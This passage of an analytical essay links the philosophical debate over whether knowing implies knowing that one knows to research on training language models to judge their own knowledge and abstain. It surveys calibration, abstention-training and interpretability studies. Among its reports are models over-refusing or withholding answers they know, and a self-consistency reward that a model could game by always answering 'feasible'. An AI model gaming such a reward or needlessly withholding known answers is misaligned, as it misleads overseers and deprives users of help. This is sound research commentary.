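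In the remaining exception, reflection undermines the belief. A lecturer knows that she will teach logic next year. If she asks herself whether she will die in a traffic accident before then, she may lose her confidence that she will teach, and so she cannot use that belief to rule out the accident. Similarly, someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup may start to wonder how good their memory is when asked whether they *know* this. Das and Salow think that such a person also has to give up the premise that Germany won, or at least stop relying on it, because "Sure, Germany won, but do I know this?" sounds strange. This exception does not cover a model that doubts itself but keeps answering correctly, since it has lost no knowledge.

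Das and Salow therefore defend the restricted principle that anyone who knows p, and is able to apply KNOW to p, is in a position to know that they know p. They do not fully define "able", but say it should mean whatever it has to mean for a similarly restricted closure principle to be true. Their principle would still be false if someone could draw ordinary deductive conclusions from p but could not come to know that they know p, so the restriction does not exclude every counterexample in advance.

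### Where the analogy breaks down

The table shows that when the premise is true but not known, OR gives a true conclusion and KNOW gives a false one. This difference matters if knowledge has to be safe from easy error.

Das and Salow illustrate the problem with a version of the Mr Magoo example. Magoo is looking at a 100-inch tree. Whenever he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter.

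1. Magoo judges that the tree is at least 95 inches tall. This would still be true of any tree up to 5 inches shorter, so his belief is safe, and he knows it.
2. He applies KNOW and concludes, truly, that he knows the tree is at least 95 inches tall.
3. He could easily have been looking at a tree 98 inches tall. He would still have judged it to be at least 95 inches tall, and this would have been true.
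4. But he would not have known it, because he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree of 93 inches.
5. In that case he would still have applied KNOW, and his conclusion that he knew would have been false.

His actual belief that he knows therefore seems unsafe, even though his belief about the tree is safe. The problem would not have arisen if he had used OR to conclude that the tree was at least 95 inches tall or an oak.

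The same worry applies to any view that treats knowledge as, roughly, true belief formed by a reliable method. A method can be reliable even if the person using it has no reliable way to tell that it is. It seems to follow that people can know things without being able to know that they know them.

### What an inferred belief is based on

Das and Salow's answer depends on a refinement to safety that is needed anyway. Safety should exclude only errors that the person could easily have made *on the same basis*. Suppose someone hears a reliable doorbell and concludes that a visitor has arrived. She knows this, even if a friend might easily have told her the same thing falsely on a day when nobody came. That possible error doesn't count against her knowledge, because she would have formed the false belief in a very different way.

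The argument now depends on what the basis of an inferred belief is. Das and Salow test the options with an example of deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that the field contains a sheep or a cow. The sheep had nearly escaped a few seconds earlier. If it had escaped, someone would have stopped her from looking and told her, falsely, that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have drawn the same conclusion. She clearly knows that the field contains a sheep or a cow, because she saw the sheep.

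| Proposed basis of the inferred belief | "There is a sheep or a cow" | Magoo's "I know it is at least 95 inches" |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to follow the rule | unsafe | unsafe |
| Trying to follow the rule, starting from a belief based on sight | safe | unsafe |
| Following the rule | safe | safe |

Das and Salow reject the option that the basis is just trying to follow the rule, because then the woman would not know that there is a sheep or a cow, and closure would fail. If the basis is following the rule, a nearby case counts only if the person *knows* the premise there. Magoo does not know the premise in the case of the 98-inch tree, so his error there does not count. Nobody can follow KNOW and reach a false conclusion, so every belief formed by following it is safe. Das and Salow also assume that beliefs inferred by different rules have the same kind of basis, so the conclusion about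 OR from the sheep example also applies to KNOW.

An opponent of the axiom would want the middle option, since it preserves closure and still counts Magoo's belief as unsafe. Das and Salow reject it because they think a basis should help to explain why a belief is true. The woman's belief is true because she deduced it from something she knew. It is irrelevant that she knew that thing by sight, since her belief would also have been true if she had known it from a trustworthy witness. They compare citing sight here to explaining why a ball came to rest at the bottom of a basin by citing the exact point where someone released it, when it would have ended up there from any point on the rim.

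This seems a weak reason to reject the middle option. An explanation that mentions the woman's eyesight has more detail than it needs, but it still explains why her belief is true.

If their answer works, the argument from reliability fails too. A person who is reliable without being *reliably* reliable can still reliably form the belief that they know, because that belief can rest on the knowledge itself. Das and Salow concede that they have shown only that the belief is safe, and knowledge may require more than safety. They think that if someone denies that beliefs inferred by KNOW have the same kind of basis as other inferred beliefs, there is no principled way to decide what Magoo's belief is based on, so safety supports neither side.

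### Same basis or similar basis

Williamson raises the most serious objection in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*. He imagines looking from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. You can see roughly, but not exactly, where the hand is pointing. Suppose you form a belief about its position. Which of the beliefs you might have formed instead have the same basis?

If the hand had been one degree further round, you could not have told the difference, so the belief you would have formed then should count as having the same basis as your actual belief. A belief formed with the hand pointing the opposite way should not count, because everything would have looked different. But having the same basis is a transitive relation, so if each small step preserves the basis, any number of them do. An unmarked clock also looks the same all the way round, so a one-degree difference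 should change the basis everywhere or nowhere. If it changes the basis nowhere, 180 one-degree steps lead to the opposite side of the clock on the same basis. Errors made there would then count against your belief, and you could learn nothing by looking. If it changes the basis everywhere, each position has its own basis, no nearby error counts, and any true belief about the hand is safe, even a lucky one.

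Williamson concludes that safety should depend on *similar* bases, because similarity is not transitive. You then know p only if p is true in all the cases similar to your own. But you might not know p in one of those cases, because it is similar to further cases where p is false. The relevant cases then don't all share knowledge of p, so knowing p cannot be a common basis for the belief that you know p. He calls talk of bases "a Trojan horse for transitivity", the property that axiom 4 requires of accessibility.

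Das and Salow could reply that a belief's content breaks the symmetry of the clock. If you believe that the hand is not at 6, perhaps your belief has the same basis at every position where you would know this. But this group of positions would end between two that you cannot tell apart, so a false belief just outside the group would not count against a true belief just inside it. That seems to defeat the purpose of safety, which was to count errors that people could easily have made. Williamson's approach also handles the sheep example. Being told about a sheep is not similar to seeing one, and "a sheep or a cow" is true wherever "a sheep" is. Closure therefore holds without positive introspection, and the analogy between the two fails.

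Tarnowski (2026), in *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, argues against the assumption that a rule is good if following it always leads to the truth. He describes a plainly bad rule that meets this standard. Applied to Magoo's tree, it would read "if the tree is not i inches tall, believe that it is not i + 1 inches tall". If the margin-for-error principle is correct, anyone who knows the premise will reach a true conclusion. But applying the rule repeatedly leads, as in Williamson's argument, to the false belief that the tree is not its actual height. At some step, the rule must therefore have led from knowledge to a belief that was true but not knowledge. On Das and Salow's account of bases, even that belief would be safe, so the further condition on knowledge that they leave open would have to rule it out.

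Tarnowski accepts transparency for belief, because BEL gives a true conclusion even when the premise is false. On his view, people who believe p can know that they believe it, but people who know p cannot always know that they know it. Applied to a language model, this would mean that the model can tell what its answer is but not always whether that answer is knowledge.

### A test that every belief passes

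Even if Das and Salow are right, KNOW is a poor test for when to abstain. An agent that falsely believes p can also try to follow the rule, and it will conclude that it knows p. For example, the citizen who has not heard of Lincoln's assassination considers whether Lincoln is President, answers yes, and concludes that he knows it.

Suppose a system has no opinion on 100 of 1,000 questions and believes an answer to each of the other 900. It knows 700 of these answers and is wrong about the other 200. If it judges its knowledge by KNOW, it will return "known" 900 times. This second-order judgement is complete, since it misses none of the 700 known answers, but it is not sound, since it also counts the 200 wrong answers as known. A system that answers only when it returns "known" will therefore give the same 200 wrong answers as a system with no second-order judgement.

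The rule keeps a system silent when it has no opinion, because the system then has no premise to apply the rule to. Byrne points out that people in this position can also know that they do not know. Someone with no idea where the local hawks are can easily tell that he does not know whether one is on the fence post. He must find this out in some other way, since KNOW never yields the conclusion that one does not know. The rule may not keep a language model silent, however, because the model can produce some answer to almost any question. If producing an answer counts as believing it, the rule will permit every answer the model produces.

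Das and Salow acknowledge that people may have no reliable method for telling whether they know something, one that gives "yes" when they know and "no" when they don't. They argue that knowing that one knows does not require such a method, since a similar requirement for ordinary knowledge would lead to scepticism. This is a reasonable defence of positive introspection, but a developer who wants a model to abstain when it doesn't know needs such a method.

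Tarnowski suggests that the wording of the question hides this weakness. Someone who asks "Do you know that it's raining?" normally assumes that it is raining and wants to find out whether you have noticed, so looking out of the window is a good way to answer. If they ask "Do you only believe that, or do you know it?", it makes sense to consider how reliable your source is. The decision to abstain depends on the answer to the second kind of question.

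He therefore proposes a replacement for KNOW: if you believe p, and your belief has good credentials, believe that you know p. He thinks he knows that the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising was in 1943, because he lives in Warsaw, is well acquainted with the history of the war and is good at remembering dates. He also believes that it will rain in three days, but he has a low opinion of long-range forecasts, so he doesn't conclude that he knows it. This rule can prevent errors that KNOW would allow, but it can also lead someone to withhold what they know. If the forecast was reliable, he knew that it would rain but didn't recognise that he knew, so positive introspection failed.

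### The same-basis condition

A separate check can fail even when the source of the belief is working well. Immerman gives the example of someone who sees that her cat is on the couch and wants to know whether her belief is knowledge. If she has to get her eyes tested to find out, and the optometrist is a fraud, her eyes could still give her knowledge about the cat, but the test would give her no knowledge about her eyes. Positive introspection will have counterexamples of this kind whenever the judgement "I know" needs a separate source.

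Immerman defends a view he finds in Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher. On this view, whenever people acquire knowledge, its source also puts them in a position to know that they have it, so they don't need a second source. Seeing a cat, for example, puts you in a position to know both that the cat is there and that you know it. Ordinary conversation gives this some support. If a stranger tells you that the station is to the right and a friend asks whether you now know the way, it is natural to say yes, although you haven't checked whether the stranger is reliable.

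Kumārila also held that misperceiving is not a kind of perceiving. Someone who takes mother-of-pearl for silver sees the mother-of-pearl correctly and then applies the wrong concept. Immerman uses this to answer the argument from safety much as Das and Salow do. Magoo's belief about the tree is based on perception when he knows and on something else when he falls just short of knowing, even if he cannot tell the difference.

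Both defences of the axiom require that a system satisfying it in this way judge whether it knows an answer on the same basis that it uses to produce the answer. Suppose a model answers from facts it learned in training but judges whether it knows an answer by how familiar the topic looks. It may then report that it doesn't know the answer to a question about an obscure river, even though it answers that question correctly every time.

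The condition is not enough for abstention, because a model that bases its verdict only on having an answer will label false answers "known" too. Das and Salow face a version of this problem when they ask whether someone who applies KNOW bases the conclusion on their knowledge of p or only on their belief in p. The conclusion is guaranteed to be safe only if it is based on knowledge. In a machine, the verdict would have to depend on whatever makes the answer reliable, and change when that is missing.

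## Judgements of one's own knowledge fitted by training

A developer can give a model a second-order judgement without working out what makes its answers reliable. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Collect questions whose correct answers are on record.
2. Have the model answer each question, usually several times, and measure how often it is correct.
3. Train an output to predict that accuracy from the question.

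The trained output is then used to judge new questions. Training favours any feature that predicts accuracy on the collected questions, whether or not that feature makes answers reliable, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the judgement depends on.

### Predicting accuracy from the question

The procedure goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They measured this probability as the share of a model's answers, sampled at a temperature of 1, that were correct.

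For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they drew 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training data received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The new output reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model has written any answer, and the researchers trained it together with the rest of the model. If a is the share of correct answers and q is the output, the average loss on the question is

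−a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q).

This is smallest when q = a, so an output that minimised the loss on every question would report the model's accuracy exactly.

On new trivia questions the output was well calibrated. To measure how well it separated questions the model could answer from the others, Kadavath and colleagues used a score called AUROC. It is the chance that a random question of the first kind gets a higher output than a random question of the second kind, so guessing scores 0.5. The largest model's scores depended heavily on the training questions:

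| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Code | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The output's calibration carried over to new subjects less well than its ability to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. After training on trivia alone, the output was low for nearly every story completion, so a system with a fixed threshold would have declined many that it could do. On word problems, which neither training set included, the output was underconfident after training on trivia alone and overconfident after broader training. The same method can therefore lead a system to withhold answers it knows in one unfamiliar subject and give false answers in another.

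Some results suggest that the model had learned more than a list of easy topics. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although training had included no such articles.

Other results suggest that much of the output reflects how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design trained on different text. On questions that only one model got right, that model's average P(IK) was 46% or 48%, depending on the model. On questions that only the other got right, it was 41%. The output therefore depended partly on the particular model, but the difference was only five to seven percentage points.

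Accuracy at a temperature of 1 is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time. The working sense of knowledge also requires correct answers across rewordings, but these experiments sampled answers to only one wording. A developer could include rewordings in the measurement, though this would require more sampling.

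### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Other methods train a model to express the judgement in its answer. In R-Tuning, a developer asks a model a set of questions, keeps its correct answers, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and trains the model on the result. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses R-Tuning as a baseline.

A single answer is a noisy measure of whether a model knows the answer to a question. A question gets labelled as known if the model guesses luckily, and a known one can get labelled as unknown if the answer is badly formatted. An and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal states and found that known and unknown questions overlapped heavily near the boundary, in what they call a "gray zone". For a question with internal state x, the distance from the boundary w·x + b = 0 is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The researchers trained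 only on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary.

They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a score out of 100 that combines answering what the original model knew with abstaining on what it did not. Their method scored 77.1 on trivia, compared with 74.4 for R-Tuning, and 30.7 on SimpleQA, compared with 25.4. The SimpleQA score combines 94.8 for abstaining with 18.4 for answering. A small model knows few of the answers in SimpleQA, so it can abstain correctly on most questions and still do badly on the few it knows.

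Dropping borderline questions makes the labels cleaner, but it leaves the trained model without examples of the cases where margins for error matter most. Its judgements of those cases then depend on how it generalises from clear ones. The whole approach also generalises poorly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention training carries over poorly to new domains and that other fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain.

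*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) rewards a model for consistent judgements, without using correct answers. The model generates tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible, then judges the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward is the share of verdicts that agree with the majority. If six verdicts are "feasible" and two are "infeasible", the reward is 0.75, and nobody checks whether the model can do the task. The method starts from 100 human-verified examples and needs no labels after that.

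After 30 rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of self-knowledge rose from 33.6% to 43.0%. The 28% gain reported in the paper is relative to the starting score. The test checks whether the model later treats a task in line with how it classified the task when inventing it, so it also measures consistency.

Kale and Dhami also tested the same model on an outside benchmark, SelfAware, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. But *Abstain-R1* (2026) explains that nobody can answer the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, for example because they concern the distant future or have no scientific consensus. A model can learn to recognise such questions without learning which ordinary facts it lacks.

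The reward does not favour true verdicts. A model that returned "feasible" for every task would earn the maximum reward, although it would do badly on the consistency test whenever it had invented a task to be infeasible. Kale and Dhami noticed a milder form of this problem during training, when their models began to produce tasks with keywords that made agreement easy, and they added filters to remove them. They also list a temperature of 0 for the eight verdicts, which should make them almost identical, so it is unclear how much the reward could differ between tasks.

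Nor is infeasibility the same as ignorance. One of the "infeasible" tasks that their Qwen model produced was a request to extract social security numbers from customer emails. A model should decline it because of the harm involved, whatever it knows. (Rewarding agreement between a model's answers and its self-assessments has dangers of its own.)

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

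A judgement fitted to measured accuracy might still track something other than accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this on ten open-weight language models. They used multiple-choice questions so that they could calculate the exact probability a model gives to each option.

Their questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and arithmetic problems they generated themselves. They used MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems with both four and ten options, and MedMCQA with four, for a total of five dataset variants. They held out whole categories for testing. For example, a model trained on MedMCQA saw no questions about ophthalmology, physiology or skin during training.

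For a question with M options, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to option i. Yax and colleagues define two quantities:

- **Accuracy** is the probability of the correct option.
- **Output consistency** is 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the probabilities.

Output consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. The formula does not depend on which option is correct.

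| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that reliably picks the right option and one that reliably picks the same wrong option get the same consistency.

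Before training the models, Yax and colleagues asked them to state in words how likely they were to be right. These statements had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). They then added a linear output to each model and trained it, along with a small set of additional weights, to predict the original model's accuracy with the least squared error. On the held-out categories the correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. The comparison changes the form of the judgement as well as adding training, because an untrained linear output would be arbitrary.

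The additional weights left the trained copy unable to answer questions, so a system built this way needs the original model to answer and the trained copy to judge. The philosophical defences of positive introspection require both to rely on the same basis, and it is an open question whether the two models do.

The errors behind the correlation of 0.73 follow a pattern. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on MedMCQA and predicted its accuracy on the held-out medical topics. Its predictions were accurate for questions that it reliably got right, but they were also high for many questions on which its accuracy was close to zero because it reliably picked the same wrong option. They never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower than that. The predictions correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with its accuracy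 (0.81).

On arithmetic, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected this was because the held-out questions, multiplications by a single digit, closely resembled the training questions. They therefore tested every trained model on all five variants and subtracted the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means the judgement follows accuracy more closely than consistency.

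| Training questions | Test questions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five variants | −0.13 |

The same change appeared at the level of individual questions. Another network measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. Predictions were closer to accuracy for similar questions and closer to consistency for dissimilar ones. A judgement trained on 18 medical categories already followed consistency in the other three, so the range of questions that count as near the training data is small.

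The judgement began to track consistency early in training. Later, it came to match the model's accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but on held-out topics in MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA it continued to follow consistency. When Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with an output attached halfway through each network, the judgement still tracked consistency but mostly did not track accuracy. The consistency signal was therefore not just a copy of the final answer probabilities.

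Their explanation is that a model trained on text that contains errors may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. On an unfamiliar question, consistency is then the best available guide, and there may be no internal check that catches the errors. The model is in the same position as Williamson's citizen who has not heard that Lincoln is dead. On familiar questions, a judgement trained on the model's record of right and wrong answers can do better than consistency, much as an outside observer who knew that record could.

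These were small, compressed models that answered without reasoning first. Larger models that reason at length may behave differently. But a model of any size that knows an answer in the working sense gives it consistently. A judgement that perfectly tracked consistency would therefore return "known" for every known answer, as positive introspection requires. It would also return "known" for every error that the model makes consistently. Such a judgement would still be better than Das and Salow's rule KNOW, which endorses every belief, because it would reject inconsistent answers.

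### Withheld answers and false answers

Say that a judgement *endorses* an answer when it returns "known". Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and knows the answers to 600, and that a fitted judgement endorses 90% of the known answers and 20% of the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every answer the model does not know is wrong. If the system answers only when the judgement endorses the answer, the questions divide as follows:

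| | Endorsed, so the system answers | Not endorsed, so it abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known** | 540 correct answers | 60 known answers withheld | 600 |
| **Not known** | 80 false answers | 320 false answers avoided | 400 |
| **Total** | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The system gives 620 answers, of which 87% are correct. Without the judgement it would give 1,000 answers, of which 60% would be correct.

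Positive introspection fails in the 60 cases where the model knows the answer but does not judge that it knows. Each failure causes a needless abstention. The 80 false answers occur where the model judges that it knows the answer but does not, and these cases do not violate positive introspection.

If a developer removed all 60 failures of the axiom and changed nothing else, the system would give 680 answers, 600 of them correct. The share of correct answers would rise from 87% to 88%, but users would still receive 80 false ones. Removing the unsound endorsements instead would leave 540 answers, all correct, and the same 60 needless abstentions.

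A single score can hide this difference. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, asked 18 models hard questions and then whether they thought they knew how to solve them. The score counts correct answers that the model claims to know, plus wrong answers that it admits not knowing, as a share of all questions. By this measure the judgement in the example scores 86%, and so do two others with very different effects:

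| Judgement | Known answers withheld | False answers given | Share of given answers that are correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 80 | 87% | 86% |
| Complete but unsound | 0 | 140 | 81% | 86% |
| Sound but incomplete | 140 | 0 | 100% | 86% |
| Always claims to know | 0 | 400 | 60% | 60% |

The complete judgement satisfies the axiom and gives the most false answers of the three judgements that tie. The model that always claims to know also satisfies the axiom, trivially.

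The table also assumes that training leaves the answers unchanged. That is true when a separate judge is trained, but methods such as R-Tuning alter the model that answers. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) therefore defines known and unknown questions by the original model's performance. An and colleagues do the same, and their version of the table has a separate cell for known questions that the retrained model answers wrongly, which shows whether the model lost knowledge during training.

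As with Halpern and Pucella's randomized algorithms, the same error rates give worse results in a subject the model knows less about. If it knew 200 of the 1,000 answers, only 53% of the answers it gave would be correct.

Yax and colleagues' findings give a reason to expect the error rates to change as well. Suppose the 80 false answers are the errors that the model makes consistently, and the judgement endorses them for that reason. In a subject full of popular misconceptions, 200 of the 400 errors might be of this kind. The system would then give 740 answers, and 73% would be correct. It would still endorse 540 of the 600 known answers, so its record on the axiom would not change.

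### Using the axiom as a training constraint

A developer could try to train a fitted judgement for positive introspection by penalising low outputs on questions whose answers the model knows. The first term of Kadavath and colleagues' loss, −a log q, already does this. The second term, −(1 − a) log(1 − q), penalises high outputs on questions that the model gets wrong, which positive introspection does not require. With the first term alone, the loss is smallest when q = 1 for every question, so training would produce a model that always claims to know.

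Axiom 4 is also a condition on accessibility, so another option is to train the accessibility relation. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, describe networks that can do this. The designer chooses a set of worlds, and the network learns a number A(w, v) between 0 and 1 that represents how accessible world v is from world w. Truth also comes in degrees. To find how true Kp is at w, the network calculates

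1 − A(w, v) + (the truth of p at v)

for every world v and takes the smallest result, with a maximum of 1. A fully accessible world contributes its own truth value, and an inaccessible one has no effect. The network uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, so gradient descent can adjust the links.

Sulc and Naddour's penalty for violations of axiom 4 adds up, over all triples of worlds u, v and w,

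max(0, A(u, v) × A(v, w) − A(u, w))².

The penalty is zero exactly when accessibility is transitive in this graded sense. In the three-world example from the start, only the link between a and c is missing, so the triple a, b, c adds (1 × 1 − 0)² = 1. At this point, the term falls equally fast whether training raises A(a, c), lowers A(a, b) or lowers A(b, c). The penalty therefore favours neither the repair that removes the agent's knowledge of p nor the one that gives it new information, and which one training makes depends on the rest of the loss.

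Sulc and Naddour define similar penalties for factivity, negative introspection and two further axioms, but impose none of them in their four experiments. They acknowledge that the penalty for axiom 4 is, almost by definition, zero when the axiom holds, and that this does not show that gradient descent will reach a solution where it holds. Factivity has the further problem that it requires each world to be fully accessible from itself, while the function that produces the links can approach 1 but never reach it.

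They trained each network on its task without imposing axioms, then measured how well the learned relation satisfied the axioms. These measurements can mislead, because a triple counts as satisfying axiom 4 (transitivity) whenever its first two links are weak. In an experiment on engine wear, the relation scored 1.00 for transitivity although no triple tested it. In another, where the network had to recover a hidden graph from valid colourings of it, the average score was 0.996, but only 1% of triples tested transitivity. On those triples the score was 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 for randomly shuffled relations.

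A later tutorial, *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026), does impose axioms. It describes four simulated robots that watch a warehouse with eight shelves and four boxes. Each robot sees only some shelves, and for every shelf it reports that it knows the shelf is occupied, knows it is empty, or does not know. The worlds are the 70 possible placements of the boxes. The network has to learn from the reports which placements each robot cannot tell apart.

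Robots with working cameras satisfy the S5 axioms, since two placements that look the same to a robot are accessible from each other. When the network had reports from only 10% of the placements, adding penalties for violating these axioms supplied structure that the data lacked and raised its accuracy on the remaining placements from 21% to 91%.

Sulc then jammed one robot's camera so that shelf 7 always looked occupied. The robot now made 39 false claims to know something, 35 of them about that shelf. The effect on the learned relation depended on what training imposed:

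| Imposed during training | Result for the faulty robot |
|---|---|
| No axioms | Factivity scores 0.48, against at least 0.96 for the working robots, which exposes the fault |
| Penalties for axioms 4 and 5 | The relation fits every report, and factivity scores 0.49 |
| Penalties for all the S5 axioms | Factivity scores 0.98, as if the camera worked, and the fit to the robot's reports drops from 0.96 to 0.91 |
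| Factivity, fixed exactly | The relation cannot fit the 39 false claims, which points to the fault |

Both introspection axioms are compatible with every false claim the robot makes. A robot that sincerely but wrongly reports that a shelf is occupied can also report that it knows this, and that it knows that it knows. Only factivity distinguishes it from a working robot, and a soft penalty for violating factivity hides the difference. Sulc concludes that "an imposed axiom can no longer be checked" and advises designers to impose only axioms they know to hold.

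A penalty of this kind would have even less effect on a language model, which contains no table of accessible worlds for a developer to adjust. The developer could fit a modal network to the model's reports about what it knows and force the fitted relation to be transitive, but the language model would still give the same answers and verdicts.

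## Whether a model's judgement draws on its own internal state

Someone who sees only the question can often guess whether a model will answer it correctly. For example, nearly any model is more accurate on questions about famous people than on questions about obscure ones. A model's trained judgement of whether it knows the answer may rely on the same cue, and would then be better evidence about the question than about the model. This would not satisfy the philosophical defences of positive introspection, which require the judgement to have the same basis as the answer.

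A judgement fails this requirement if it doesn't depend on the model's internal state at all, or if it depends on a part of that state that has little to do with whether the answer is right. Researchers have looked for both failures by editing internal states and by comparing how well different models' states predict one model's errors.

### Refusal as the default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, handles names it does not recognise. According to the summary in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some property of the text, in this case that a name is familiar. This default is what an S4 agent should have, and the familiarity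 signal serves as the model's "known" verdict.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in small open models and tested what effect the signals have. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

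They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates the model's internal state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and most of the numbers a are zero for any given text. Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that were active on known entities and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best ones separated known from unknown entities for all four entity types and appeared in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

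To test whether these directions affect refusal, the researchers added a multiple of a direction d to the internal state x, replacing it with x + αd, while the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model read 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when this direction was added.

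The added vector was about twice as long as the internal state, so this shows the effect of a very strong signal. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no part of the network could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the signal. Steering had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

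These results fit Claude's default refusal only loosely. Before editing, Gemma refused some questions about unknown entities and answered others, and removing the "unknown" signal made it answer more of them. So Gemma seems closer to a system that answers unless a signal marks the name as unfamiliar. As the two-world model of S4 showed, such a system gives false answers whenever it fails to detect that it lacks the answer.

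In both designs, a false "unknown" signal causes a failure of completeness, and a false "known" signal causes a failure of soundness.

### Familiar names with unknown facts

Even an accurate familiarity signal is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a particular fact. A model may recognise a film director's name without having learned where she went to school. Recognising the name switches off refusal, and the model then guesses a school.

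Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, 600 about familiar names and 400 about unfamiliar ones. It knows the answers to 420 of the first group and 20 of the second, and whenever it does not know the answer, any answer it gives is wrong. If it answers all the questions about familiar names and abstains from the rest, it gives 420 correct answers and 180 false ones, and withholds 20 answers it knows. Positive introspection holds for 420 of the 440 known answers, or 95%, but 30% of the answers that users receive are false. Familiarity can therefore be a nearly complete test of what the model knows and still be quite unsound.

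In experiments with Gemma in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that the steering mechanism still operated on this wrong belief.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) infers from Anthropic's earlier research that the mechanism that determines whether the model knows an entity appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. The model can therefore answer questions about its own knowledge without examining the activity that produces its answers. If so, the model fails the same-basis condition, even though the familiarity signal is part of its internal state.

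In Gemma, familiarity and retrieval are at least connected. Ferrando and colleagues traced how the network retrieves a fact. Early layers gather the entity's name into its last token, and later components called attention heads copy the relevant attributes from there to the point where the answer begins. These heads attend more strongly to known entities. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known entities, and adding the "known" direction increased it. This shows that familiarity influences retrieval, but a sound judgement would need to draw on whether retrieval found the right fact.

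Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film. Adding the "known" direction made "Yes" somewhat more likely, and adding the "unknown" direction made it less likely, so the verbal reply depends partly on the familiarity signal. But the unedited model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, so its verbal judgement is not sound.

The same models may contain a better signal. Ferrando and colleagues took the questions that an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model did not refuse, and searched its internal state just before each answer for directions that separated correct answers from errors. The best direction had an AUROC of 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This result bears on soundness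 because it concerns errors that the model's refusals did not prevent.

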